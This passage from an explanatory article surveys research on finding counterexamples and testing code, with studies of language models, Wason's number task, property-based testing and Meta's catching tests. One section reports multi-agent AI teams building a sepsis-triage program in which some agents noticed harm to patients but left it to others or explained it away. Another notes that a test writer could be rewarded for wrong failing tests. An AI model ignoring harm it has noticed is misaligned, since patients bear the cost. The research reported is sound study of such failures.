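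Shi and colleagues also had to make sure that the inputs were valid, because an invalid input can make a wrong submission fail for a reason unrelated to its fault. Before trying to break any submissions, the agent tested the program that checks inputs, using forbidden inputs that it might accept and unusual but permitted ones that it might reject. The agent then corrected the checker, needing human help in fewer than 5% of cases. Judged by the corrected checker, only 71% of the tests in the older CodeContests collection had valid inputs.

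Adding the agent's tests to CodeContests+ raised the share of wrong submissions it rejects from about 85% to 96%. It still accepts about 96% of correct submissions, so the gain didn't come from rejecting more correct ones. The improvement may be smaller on new submissions, because the agent aimed its tests at wrong submissions from the same collection.

### Learning to disprove

A counterexample to a mathematical conjecture needs a proof that it works, because there is no correct program to compare the conjecture with. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to propose counterexamples and another to write the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

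Training requires many false statements, and most collections of formal mathematics consist of true ones. Li and colleagues created candidates by removing a condition from a proved theorem. For example, it is true that no even number greater than 2 is prime. Without the word "even", the statement becomes false, and 3 is a counterexample. More generally, suppose a theorem says that *C*(*x*) holds whenever *H*₁(*x*) and *H*₂(*x*) do. If *H*₁ is dropped, a counterexample is any *x*\* for which

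*H*₂(*x*\*) is true and *C*(*x*\*) is false

This *x*\* must also violate *H*₁, or it would contradict the original theorem. Li and colleagues therefore gave models partial credit for proving that a case violates the missing condition (as 3 does by being odd), even if they couldn't prove the rest. On problems held back from training, this raised first-attempt success from about 43% to 49%.

The method produced about 575,000 candidate problems. Some have no counterexample, because a theorem may remain true without one of its conditions.

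The trained models did better than existing ones on 1,058 problems adapted from textbooks of counterexamples. They solved 222 on the first attempt, compared with 127 for the best existing prover and 61 for DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model. With nine attempts they solved 302, compared with 224 for the best alternative. Some of the problems were mistranslated into Lean, so these counts may understate what the models can do. The comparison models are now old, but the result suggests that they struggled partly because they lacked practice with false statements.

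### A counterexample to Goemans's conjecture

Larger models have since refuted conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to settle. One concerns a network through which a single source supplies several customers. A plan that splits orders across several routes is easier to optimise, but a real order may have to take a single route. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved in 1999 that every split plan has an unsplit replacement that increases the load on any link by at most the size of the largest order. Goemans conjectured that this was always possible without raising the total cost.

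Dmitry Rybin announced a counterexample on 22 July 2026, after a conversation with GPT-5.6 Pro. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture*, reproduce it and analyse how the model found it. The network has seven points and nine links. Each of the three customers has one free route and one paid route:

| Customer | Order | Sent by the free route in the split plan | Sent by the paid route in the split plan | Price per unit | Cost in the split plan | Cost if the whole order takes the paid route |
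|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 30 |

The split plan costs 58. Sending any two whole orders by their free routes overloads a link that the routes share by at least one unit. For example, orders 1 and 3 together put 30 units on a link that carries 14 in the split plan. That link may carry at most 29 units, which is 14 plus the size of the largest order, 15. Any permitted unsplit plan must therefore send at least two orders by paid routes, which costs at least 60.

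*A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) proved the result in Isabelle, a proof checker. *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow* (Afrasyab, 2026) confirmed it separately with a program that tries all eight unsplit plans. Afrasyab also notes that the network is planar, meaning it can be drawn without any links crossing. Rybin had asked about the general, non-planar case, so the counterexample refutes more than he requested.

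A person can check the example by hand, but finding it took more than five hours of reasoning over four prompts. In the first round, the model assembled networks from small parts, each designed to make certain routes conflict. It reported testing 7,248 small networks and 378 larger random ones, and none worked. Connecting the parts kept creating extra routes that avoided the conflicts. In the next two rounds it worked out some restrictions, including that the orders can't all be the same size. It produced the final network in the fourth round, but the public record doesn't show how the model chose it. It then simplified the problem by treating customers 1 and 3 alike, and derived the conditions the remaining numbers had to meet.

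Ge and colleagues calculate that even on this network, only about one in 1.2 million combinations of orders, splits and prices gives a counterexample. Testing about 3.5 million random combinations would give a 95% chance of finding one, by the earlier formula for independent tests. A computer can do that fairly quickly, so the harder part was probably finding a suitable network.

Rybin's result was one of several in 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes an AI-assisted disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a function can be reversed. *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* (2026) credits Muffatti with using AI to disprove a conjecture by Liu and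 Reis.

In at least one case that year, people found a counterexample that automated systems had not. According to the University of Virginia's *Mathematicians Outperform AI in Solving a Combinatorics Problem* (2026), Petrov, Anderson and Panova combined better computational methods with new theory to find the first counterexample to the Merzon–Smirnov conjecture. It appeared at size 17, just beyond the range of earlier exhaustive searches. None of these reports includes a success rate, because people seldom announce searches that found nothing.

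### Lack of ability or lack of a reason to look

A model may miss a counterexample because it can't find one, or because it decides that the program is correct and stops looking. REFUTE can't distinguish these explanations, because every submission was wrong and the task was to break it. In VIBEPASS, the same models tested the same programs with and without knowing that there was a fault, so its results can separate the two explanations, at least roughly.

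When models first had to judge whether a program was correct, the share of programs for which they wrote a fault-revealing test fell by 11.4 points, from 61.3% to 49.9%. The scores for individual models show that about 9 of those points came from programs that a model accepted as correct but could break once it knew they were faulty. The larger problem was that the models could not expose 39% of the faults even when they knew a fault existed.

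Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted 30 of the 173 programs. When told that these were faulty, it exposed 13 of them, so it was evidently able to find those faults but had stopped too soon. It did not expose the other 17 even after being told. Each experiment ran only once and a model's answers vary, so Opus might have caught a few of the 13 on a second attempt without any hint.

For smaller models, the extra task of judging also seems to have made the tests worse. GPT-5 nano correctly called 95 programs faulty, but wrote fault-revealing tests for only 33% of them in the same answer. When it was told about the fault from the start, it did so for 66% of the same programs. When it judged first, about half of its fault-triggering inputs came with a wrong expected result. The model had already decided that the programs were faulty, so the lack of a reason to look for faults can't explain the lower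 rate.

VIBEPASS reports verdicts only on the 173 faulty programs, so a model that called everything faulty would have judged all of them correctly. Its results therefore can't establish whether telling a model that every program is faulty would be an improvement overall. The benchmark doesn't measure how often models would reject a correct program, or how long they would spend looking for a fault that isn't there.

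Mathematicians working on Goemans's conjecture had a similar problem, because they didn't know whether a counterexample existed. They had proved the conjecture for several special kinds of network, which made it look plausible. Ge and colleagues think a person could have found the counterexample by systematically adding routes to small networks, but might easily have given up after a few failures.

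Rybin's prompts were written as if the conjecture were false. Rybin asked for a counterexample from the start and, after three unsuccessful rounds, told the model in the last prompt, "It's enough of partial results". Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* attributes a proof by GPT-5.6 Sol to an instruction not to give up. Neither account compares the prompts with neutral ones, so the encouragement may have mattered less than the hours of computation that came with it.

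## Does telling a reviewer to seek counterexamples work?

For decades, psychologists have compared people advised to seek counterexamples with people given neutral instructions, mostly on Wason's number task. Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) found it easy to get people to test numbers that didn't fit their own guess at the rule, but those people were no more efficient at discovering the correct rule.

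### Advice to disconfirm

In the first of four experiments by Tweney and colleagues, the instructions explained how to look for disconfirming evidence. For example, someone who thinks the rule is "three equal numbers" could try 5, 7, 9, and if those numbers fit the rule, the idea is wrong. These instructions made no difference. In the second experiment, people heard about disconfirmation only after they had built up a strong belief from confirming evidence, and again it made no difference. In the third, the researchers taught people to consider several hypotheses at every step, and those people did worse.

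The advice may have failed because it doesn't specify which numbers people should try, and many sets that don't fit their idea, such as 6, 4, 2, don't fit the actual rule either.

Later results were mixed. Branchini and colleagues describe a card game in which people did better if they deliberately played cards they expected to be wrong. They also describe a number task in which similar advice helped only those who had two rules to find. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes another experiment in which advising people to try to disprove their hypotheses improved performance on the number task.

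### Two rules instead of one

In their fourth experiment, Tweney and colleagues asked people to find two rules. Sets of three numbers in increasing order were called DAX, and all other sets of three were called MED. After each test, people heard "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", which gave them the same information, since anything that isn't DAX is MED. But according to Skelton and Tweney (2003), in *Multiple Goal Facilitation in a Rule Discovery Task*, the share who got the rule right on their first announcement rose from about 20% to 60%. When Skelton and Tweney repeated the experiment with 30 people, the share rose from 33% to 80%.

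One explanation is that the name "MED" makes a failed test feel like a discovery. Another is that people keep using the positive test strategy but now have two rules to use it on. When they test numbers they expect to be MED, they also expect those numbers not to be DAX, so they try numbers that don't fit their first idea without having to aim for a "no".

Ball and Gale (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task*, separated the two explanations by asking some people to find two rules but labelling the answers "fits" and "does not fit". They also did better than people looking for one rule, so the names can't be the main reason. Success depended heavily on whether people tried at least one descending set, such as 6, 4, 2. The "no" that follows is consistent with "increasing by two", but it may draw attention to the order of the numbers, which people tend to overlook.

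A later experiment by Gale and Ball, summarised by Branchini and colleagues, supports this. All participants had to find two rules, DAX and MED. They all received 2, 4, 6 as an example of DAX, but the example of MED varied. About 75% succeeded when it was 6, 4, 2, which differs from the DAX example only in order. About 34% succeeded with 9, 8, 1, which is also descending but has uneven gaps, and about 20% with 4, 4, 4. Looking for a second rule was therefore little help when its example suggested the wrong difference between the rules.

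People may not need a second goal. Skelton and Tweney added a third category, ZIF, and expected performance to fall because people had more to keep track of. Between 71% and 88% of people succeeded, including those who had to find only the DAX rule. The groups were small (65 people in four conditions), but the result suggests that hearing about other categories can be enough to make people explore beyond their first idea.

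Changing the starting example can also help people discover that their idea is wrong. In an experiment by Rossi and others, which Branchini and colleagues describe, the rule was "decreasing numbers", and people were given 2, 4, 6 as an example that broke it. They formed the usual ideas about increasing numbers and tested them in the usual way, but heard "no" more than four times as often as people with the standard task. More than half found the rule on their first attempt. Their ordinary tests could reveal the error because the task had changed, not because they had learned to try to disprove their ideas.

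### Thinking in opposites

Branchini and colleagues taught people to test whether a property mattered by trying its opposite. Before the task, the experimenter showed them three shapes and listed what the shapes had in common, such as straight sides. To check whether straight sides mattered, you would try shapes with curved sides. The training used shapes so that it wouldn't give away anything about numbers. In the task, people had to write down a property of 2, 4, 6, think of its opposite, and test numbers with the opposite property.

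Of the 60 people with this training, 78% found the rule within three attempts, compared with 37% of the 60 with no training. A third group of 60 listed the properties of 2, 4, 6 and used them to choose tests, but didn't think of opposites. Only 38% of this group succeeded, so looking closely at the example was evidently not enough. The untrained group tested more sets of numbers before each attempt than either trained group, so the benefit didn't come from extra testing.

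The 2023 study compared opposites training with no training. Twenty-seven of the 60 trained people and three of the 60 untrained people found the rule on their first attempt. In the trained group, 95% tried a descending set at some point, compared with 60% of the untrained group. The two papers' results may not be independent, because both report that 47 trained and 22 untrained people succeeded, and Branchini and colleagues don't state whether they reused the earlier participants.

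A similar instruction can help people interpret evidence. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston had people with strong views on the death penalty read studies for and against its deterrent effect. Asking them to be fair and unbiased helped less than asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite. A second experiment, in which people chose questions to test an impression of somebody's personality, gave a similar result. A reviewer who finds 5 reasonable for `[5, 5, 3]` could likewise ask whether 3 would have seemed wrong.

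The opposites procedure would also help with the second-largest function, though not always. The numbers in `[7, 8, 9]` are all different, so an opposite is a list that repeats a number. `[7, 9, 9]` exposes the fault but `[8, 7, 7]` doesn't, so a reviewer who tries only one opposite may miss it. A reviewer who never notices that the numbers are all different won't think to try a repeated number.

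### The same instructions for language models

In April 2026, Jhaveri and colleagues gave both kinds of instruction to eight language models, all of which are now old. Three of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made eleven sets of results.

Each game began with three numbers that fitted a hidden rule. The model alternated between guessing the rule and testing three new numbers, for up to 45 rounds. It was told whether each new set of numbers fitted the rule, but never whether a guess was right. A game counted as solved if any guess matched the rule. Each model played 80 games under each instruction, with 16 hidden rules such as "descending", "all prime numbers" and "at least one odd".

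Like Wason, the researchers classified each test as compatible or incompatible with the player's latest guess. Another model turned each guess into a short Python function, which the researchers ran on the numbers the player tested next. With plain instructions, every model made more compatible tests than incompatible ones. GPT-4o solved nine of its 80 games, all with its first guess, so its tests never led it to a correct rule it hadn't already guessed.

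One of the two special prompts told the model to pick a feature of the example and test numbers with the opposite feature. The other asked for a DAX rule and a MED rule. The results, averaged across models, were:

| | Plain instructions | Think in opposites | Find two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning: games solved | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| With reasoning: incompatible tests per compatible test | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
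| Without reasoning: games solved | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Without reasoning: incompatible tests per compatible test | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The paper's headline figure, a rise from 42% to 56%, averages the two prompts and covers only the six sets of results with reasoning. Without reasoning, neither prompt changed the mix of tests significantly, and asking for two rules made the models worse. Models without reasoning wrote only about ten tokens per turn, little more than the answer, so they had no room to list a feature and work out its opposite. That may be why the instructions had so little effect, though the experiment didn't isolate the reason.

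Models with a higher ratio of incompatible tests generally solved more games, but the ratio alone doesn't explain their success. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models also solved more games with a lower ratio. Reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses from the same evidence.

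Jhaveri and colleagues also ran a shorter game in which three models chose from a list of possible rules and could make only four tests. With the opposites prompt, Qwen3-14B's ratio rose from 0.87 to 1.91, but it solved 79% of the games with or without the prompt. The researchers suggest that this version was too easy for a better testing strategy to matter much. Still, the result shows that a model can follow the instruction and test differently without getting more answers right.

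The benefit also depended on the kind of rule. For the models with reasoning, the average shares of games solved were:

| What the hidden rule concerned | Plain instructions | Think in opposites | Find two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the numbers | 31% | 46% | 45% |
| Odd and even numbers | 26% | 50% | 38% |
| Positive and negative numbers | 14% | 26% | 72% |
| Other properties, such as being prime | 65% | 71% | 57% |

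Asking for two rules was very effective for rules about signs but slightly harmful in the last row. Thinking in opposites gave smaller gains but helped with every kind of rule. Which prompt looked better therefore depended on the kind of rule tested.

### Making the habit permanent

A prompt has to be repeated every time, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to train two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to test this way without one. They first had models play 1,600 games with the opposites prompt, then trained a model to reproduce the tests and reasoning from those games when given only the plain instructions. The training games used different rules from the final games.

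Training on its own games raised the 32B model's solve rate from 41% to 64%, about the same as with the prompt. The 8B model improved from 21% to 35%, which was not quite statistically significant. Training on the larger model's opposites games raised the 8B model to 59%, but training on the larger model's ordinary games also raised it to 44%, so much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger player.

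To test whether the habit carried over to a different task, the study used the Blicket task, which psychologists designed for children. Some objects turn on a machine, and the player has to work out which ones and in what combination. After training only on number games, the 32B model solved 77% of these puzzles, up from 57%, while the 8B model barely changed (32% to 34%). The untrained 32B model solved even more, 86%, when given an opposites prompt written for the task.

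The researchers also gave both models competition mathematics problems. When a model answered wrongly, they told it so and let it try again, up to five times. On AIME 2025, an American school competition, the trained 8B model eventually solved 60% of the problems, compared with 33% for the untrained one. On a harder collection, Beyond AIME, the trained model solved 40% and the untrained one 30%. Both differences were significant, but the 32B model's gains, from 73% to 80% on AIME 2025 and from 52% to 54% on Beyond AIME, were not.

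The training thus carried over clearly to the Blicket puzzles in the larger model and to mathematics in the smaller one. The researchers suggest that the larger model had less room to improve at mathematics. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the smaller one gained so little on the puzzles. The mathematics test also had no comparison with a model trained on ordinary number games, so some of the gain might have come from the extra training itself rather than from thinking in opposites.

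The models were also told each time that their answer was wrong, so the mathematics test measured whether they could abandon a failed approach. But a reviewer usually has to find out first whether the answer is wrong.

### From number rules to code

None of these games involved reviewing code, and their design favoured tests that the player expected to fail. Like Wason, Jhaveri and colleagues chose mostly broad rules, such as "at least one odd number". That rule covers seven-eighths of all sets of three, so a player's first idea is likely to be too narrow. A few rules were very narrow, such as "all cube numbers", which covers about one set in 11,000 within the range the researchers used. With such a narrow rule, a player whose guess is too broad needs compatible tests to find the mistake, as Klayman and Ha's analysis predicts.

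A reviewer who wrongly believes that a program is correct also holds too broad a belief, so only a compatible test, such as `[5, 5, 3]` expecting 3, can expose the fault. Telling this reviewer to make more incompatible tests would be meaningless, or would lead them to try inputs that the specification doesn't allow.

Thinking in opposites carries over better to code review because it starts from the features of an example, not from the result the reviewer predicts. Going from `[7, 8, 9]` to a list with repeats makes sense whether the reviewer expects the function to pass or fail. But players in the number games got a reliable "yes" or "no" immediately after every test, while a code reviewer sees only the program's output and still has to work out whether it is right. Reasoning prompts didn't help the test writers in Konstantinou and colleagues' study, whose main difficulty seemed to be working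 out the expected results. A prompt that improves only the choice of inputs could therefore leave most of that difficulty in place.

A wasted test also carries no penalty in the games. In code review, telling a model to find fault can make it reject more correct programs, as GPT-4o did when Jin and Chen asked it for a fix. A fair test of the opposites prompt would need to include both correct and faulty programs and count false rejections.

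### Rewarding a tester for breaking code

Researchers can also train a model to look for faults by rewarding it for finding them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned a reward more likely. Li and colleagues used this idea to train models to disprove false theorems. For code, researchers can train two models against each other, one to write programs and one to test them. The first earns a reward when its programs pass the tests, and the second earns a reward when its tests expose a fault.

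If the test writer earned a reward for every test that failed, it could write a test that wrongly expects 7 from `[7, 8, 9]`, and even a correct program would fail it. The reward therefore has to go only to fault-revealing tests, which fail on the program under review but pass on a program known to be correct.

In *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) trained two models in this adversarial way. Their test writer, the small model Qwen3-4B, wrote better tests than the same model trained on human-written tests. It also did better than GPT-4.1, a much larger model that is now old.

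This kind of reward affects both the input and the expected result, while an instruction to think in opposites affects only the input. It also keeps the task from becoming too easy, because the program writer learns to avoid the faults that the tester already catches. But the tester only gets practice on mistakes that the program writer makes. If the program writer always handles ties correctly, a test with a tie never earns a reward, so the reward doesn't teach the tester to write one.

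### Putting one agent in charge

In a team of AI agents, it also matters who has the job of looking for problems. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared single agents with teams in November 2026, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. The researchers made sure that no program could do both, and used the share of sepsis cases caught as the safety score.

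A single agent built the whole program, while the team's manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model, the team's program caught sepsis 59 percentage points less often than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but one point with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap by adding reviewers who had to approve each programmer's work. They tried dedicated reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and the manager as reviewer, but none of these reliably helped. Telling the reviewers to test how each piece affected the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either, although that is close to telling them to look for failures outside the assigned task.

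It worked better to name one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file. Giving every programmer the same responsibility and permission did not eliminate the gap. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

To find out why, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' records. It noted whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained once they had accounted for those three actions:

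| Arrangement | Advantage in sepsis cases caught | Advantage left after accounting for the three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both | 32 points | 12 points |

The lead seems to have helped mainly by making sure somebody ran the finished program and acted on the results. Agents in ordinary teams more often stayed within their own part of the work, and some noticed harm but left it for others or explained it away. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The document appears instead to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts. The model that read the records had the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations.

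The gap was harder to explain on the second programming task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Combining the lead and the document again worked best, but the three actions consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, although it had the largest on the sepsis task.

The two goals in these experiments conflicted, so a low safety score doesn't necessarily mean that a team missed a fault. The team could have known that its program would miss sepsis cases and accepted that to save money. The experiments don't show how a safety lead would affect false rejections, since no team reviewed a finished program that was already correct. But they do suggest why adding reviewers can achieve so little. If each reviewer approves one part, no one has the job of running the parts together, and the failure may lie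 in how they interact.

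## Which testing methods reach inputs that nobody suggested?

A reviewer who thinks in opposites first has to notice that the numbers in `[7, 8, 9]` are all different. Other testing methods depend less on what the reviewer notices, because a procedure or a computer supplies the inputs. Each still leaves something to the tester:

| Method | Where the inputs come from | Where the expected result comes from | What the tester can still get wrong |
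|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence-class and boundary analysis | Groups of similar inputs, and the edges between groups | The tester works it out from the specification | Which features define the groups |
| Fuzzing | Random or automatically altered inputs | Nowhere, since the tool looks only for crashes and similar failures | What counts as a failure |
| Property-based testing | A random generator | A rule that every right answer obeys | The rule and the generator's settings |
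| Metamorphic testing | Altered copies of existing inputs | The program's own answer to the original input | How each alteration should affect the answer |
| Differential testing | Any source, often a random generator | A second program | Anything that both programs get wrong |

### Edges and random inputs

Čaušević and colleagues added equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs, to test-driven development. Boundary analysis tests the edges of these groups, where a programmer may have written `<` instead of `<=`. For the second-largest function, a tester might start with the length of the list. An answer needs at least two numbers, so the tester tries `[4]`, `[4, 9]` and `[4, 9, 6]`. The specification doesn't define the result for `[4]`, and the function gets the other two right.

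Counting distinct values works better. The specification requires an answer only when a list has at least two distinct values, so the tester tries lists with exactly two. `[4, 9]` passes again, but among lists of three numbers the tester will soon reach `[5, 5, 3]`, which fails. A tester can find this edge case from the word "distinct" in the specification, but someone working from the code and its examples would have little reason to count distinct values.

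A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes, the simplest partial oracle. It would report the error on an empty list but not the wrong answers for ties, even if it triggered many of them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies bugs like these, which break the unwritten rules for how software should work but seldom set off an automatic alarm. It compares four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

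Random inputs can also come from too narrow a range. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues give the example of a search function in Java's standard library. It found the midpoint between two positions by adding them and halving the sum, but in a very large array the sum was too big for the integer type it used. The fault survived for nearly a decade because nobody tested the function on large enough arrays, and a random generator limited to arrays of a thousand items would never have found it.

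Even with the right range, the number of random tests needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the fault. *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug*, by the company Theorem, describes a technique that combines random tests with reasoning about the program's structure, so that the computing needed grows only with the logarithm of the rarity.

### A property-based test, step by step

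Property-based testing adds a better oracle to random inputs. QuickCheck, a tool released in 2000 for the language Haskell, made the method popular, and Hypothesis offers it for Python. The tester states a property, which is a partial oracle that must hold for every permitted input, such as the rule that the second largest distinct value is smaller than the largest:

```
from hypothesis import given, assume, strategies as st

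@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 9)))
def test_below_largest(values):
    assume(len(set(values)) >= 2)
    assert second_largest(values) < max(values)
```

The line that starts with `@given` asks for random lists of whole numbers from 0 to 9. The `assume` line discards lists with fewer than two distinct values, which the specification doesn't cover, and the `assert` line states the property. When a list breaks the property, the tool "shrinks" it, which means that it tries simpler lists and keeps any that still fail. A run might go like this:

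| Step | List | Function returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | `[4]` | Not run | Discarded |
| Generate | `[2, 7, 5]` | 5 | Property holds |
| Generate | `[3, 8, 6, 8]` | 8 | Property fails, because 8 is also the largest |
| Remove the 3 | `[8, 6, 8]` | 8 | Still fails, so keep the shorter list |
| Remove the 6 | `[8, 8]` | Not run | Discarded, so put the 6 back |
| Remove an 8 | `[6, 8]` | 6 | Property holds, so put the 8 back |
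| Lower the 6 to 0 | `[8, 0, 8]` | 8 | Still fails, so keep the change |
| Lower both 8s to 1 | `[1, 0, 1]` | 1 | Still fails, so keep the change |
| Sort the list | `[0, 1, 1]` | 1 | Still fails, and no simpler list does |

The tester receives `[0, 1, 1]`, where the repeated maximum is hard to overlook. Nobody had to think of ties.

The tester could still have gone wrong in several ways. The property is weak, since a function that always returned the smallest number would satisfy it. The tester could fix that by also requiring that the result be in the list and that no other item lie between it and the largest. A tester who assumed that the numbers would always differ might set Hypothesis to generate lists without repeats, and then, again, no input would expose the fault. Or the tester might take the property from the code and check that the result is the second-to-last item of the sorted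 list, a test the faulty function would always pass.

People may also find properties harder to write than examples. *Ranking Programs using Black Box Testing* (Claessen, Hughes and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which 13 students wrote and tested small Haskell programs, seven with QuickCheck and six with ordinary example-based tests. For one task, the researchers could run each student's tests on everybody's programs. Three of the QuickCheck students wrote tests that exposed faults in 8, 10 and 11 programs, while the best example-based suite exposed faults in 8. The other four QuickCheck students exposed none, three of them because they handed in no tests. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, and QuickCheck's inventors were among the researchers.

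### Models that write properties

A language model can do the part that the students found difficult. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1, now an old model, and ran it on 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote Hypothesis tests and ran them. If a test failed, the agent judged whether the test or the package was at fault, and it wrote a report only if it decided the package was.

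It wrote 984 reports, at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 50, judged 56% of them valid, and would have reported 32% to the package's maintainers. The reports were difficult to judge, because the two agreed only modestly before discussing them (0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Claude then scored all the reports, and 18 of the 21 with full marks were valid.

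Maaz and colleagues estimate the cost at about $10 per valid fault, excluding the time people spent on checking. They assume that 56% of all reports are valid, although that figure comes from a sample drawn only from the 80% that scored best in an earlier round of grading.

The researchers sent five of the most interesting findings to maintainers, who had merged three patches by the time of the paper. One bug was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where rounding sometimes caused a function to return a negative number when it never should. Another was in a function that should split a collection into chunks. The agent tested whether joining the chunks gave back the original, and found that the function kept returning the first chunk.

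The fifth finding was that a date function sometimes put Easter on a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function could also use the older Julian calendar, though they agreed it was confusing. In another case, the agent expected a class called `LookupDict` to behave like a Python dictionary, but its maintainer had already said it wasn't meant to. Both false alarms came from reasonable but wrong guesses about what the programmers intended.

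To limit such guesses, the prompt restricted the agent to testing properties that the documentation, comments or surrounding code clearly supported. The drawback is that the agent is unlikely to test a requirement nobody wrote down. An agent that saw only the code for the second-largest function and an example such as `[7, 8, 9]` would have no good evidence that repeats don't count.

### Comparing two answers

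When no one knows the right answer, a tester can still check whether two answers fit together. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. Maaz and colleagues gave their agent the example sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*), which anyone can check without knowing either value. Here are three relations for the second-largest function, each starting from the documentation's own example, `[7, 8, 9]`:

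| Change to the list | Effect on the right answer | Faulty function's answers, before and after | Exposes the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse it | None | 8 and 8 | No |
| Add 10 to every number | Rises by 10 | 8 and 18 | No |
| Write the whole list twice | None | 8 and 9 | Yes |

The third relation turns an example that could never reveal the fault into one that does. It fails for every list of two or more numbers with no repeats, so the tester doesn't need to find a lucky input. It passes on `[5, 5, 3]`, though, because the function returns 5 both times and the relation checks only that the answers agree. The tester also has to know that repeats don't count, because if they did, the answer should change to 9.

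Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for differences in their outputs. The second program might be `sorted(set(values))[-2]`, which removes repeats before sorting. It returns 3 for `[5, 5, 3]`, so random lists of digits would soon reveal a difference. The outputs also differ for `[5, 5]`, where the first program returns 5 and the second stops with an error, but that shows only that the specification doesn't cover this case. If the second programmer also overlooked ties, both programs would return the same wrong answer.

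### Tests that should fail

The second program can also be an earlier version of the first. Meta uses earlier versions to look for faults in proposed changes. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hardening tests from catching tests. A hardening test passes when written and stays in the test suite as a regression test. A catching test should fail on the proposed change, so the programmer can correct it before it takes effect.

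Suppose the second-largest function used to remove repeats, and a colleague proposes dropping that step to make it faster. A test that expects 3 from `[5, 5, 3]` passes on the old version and fails on the new one. A tool that writes hardening tests would discard it. The failure doesn't prove the change is wrong, since the customer may have asked for ties to count. Becker and colleagues therefore treat such a test as a candidate until someone confirms that the change in behaviour was a mistake.

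They compared several ways of getting models to write candidates:

| Tests | Number | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded hardening tests that had failed on the new version | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% |
| Written for the old version, and only had to pass on it | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% |
| Written for the old version, and had to raise coverage | 1,440 | 14 | 1.0% |
| Written for the old version, and had to catch mutants | 754 | 6 | 0.8% |
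| Aimed at the change, treating it as a fault | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% |
| Aimed at mistakes that the change might introduce | 811 | 52 | 6.4% |

For the last row, a model inferred the purpose of the change from the code, title and summary, and listed ways a programmer might get it wrong. It built a faulty version of the old program for each risk and wrote tests to catch those versions. The workflow then ran the tests on the real change. This method found candidates for 7.9% of the changes, compared with 4.0% when the model treated the change itself as a fault.

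Becker and colleagues report that tests aimed at the change produced about four times as many candidates as hardening tests that had to raise coverage or catch mutants. They produced less than twice as many as tests that only had to pass on the old version.

Most candidates were false alarms. Engineers examined 600 by hand to learn what false alarms looked like, such as a test that failed because its own set-up was broken. Fixed rules and a panel of language models then helped sort the candidates. The team discarded those that the models rated least likely to be real, which cut human review by about 70%. The researchers believe that this lost no real faults.

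The team contacted programmers about 41 candidates. Eight were real faults, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most, because the team described the change in behaviour and asked whether the programmer had expected it, so nobody had to read a test first. A success rate of one in five might be intolerable if each false alarm took an hour. The paper doesn't estimate how many faulty changes the system missed, so the eight faults don't measure how thorough it is.

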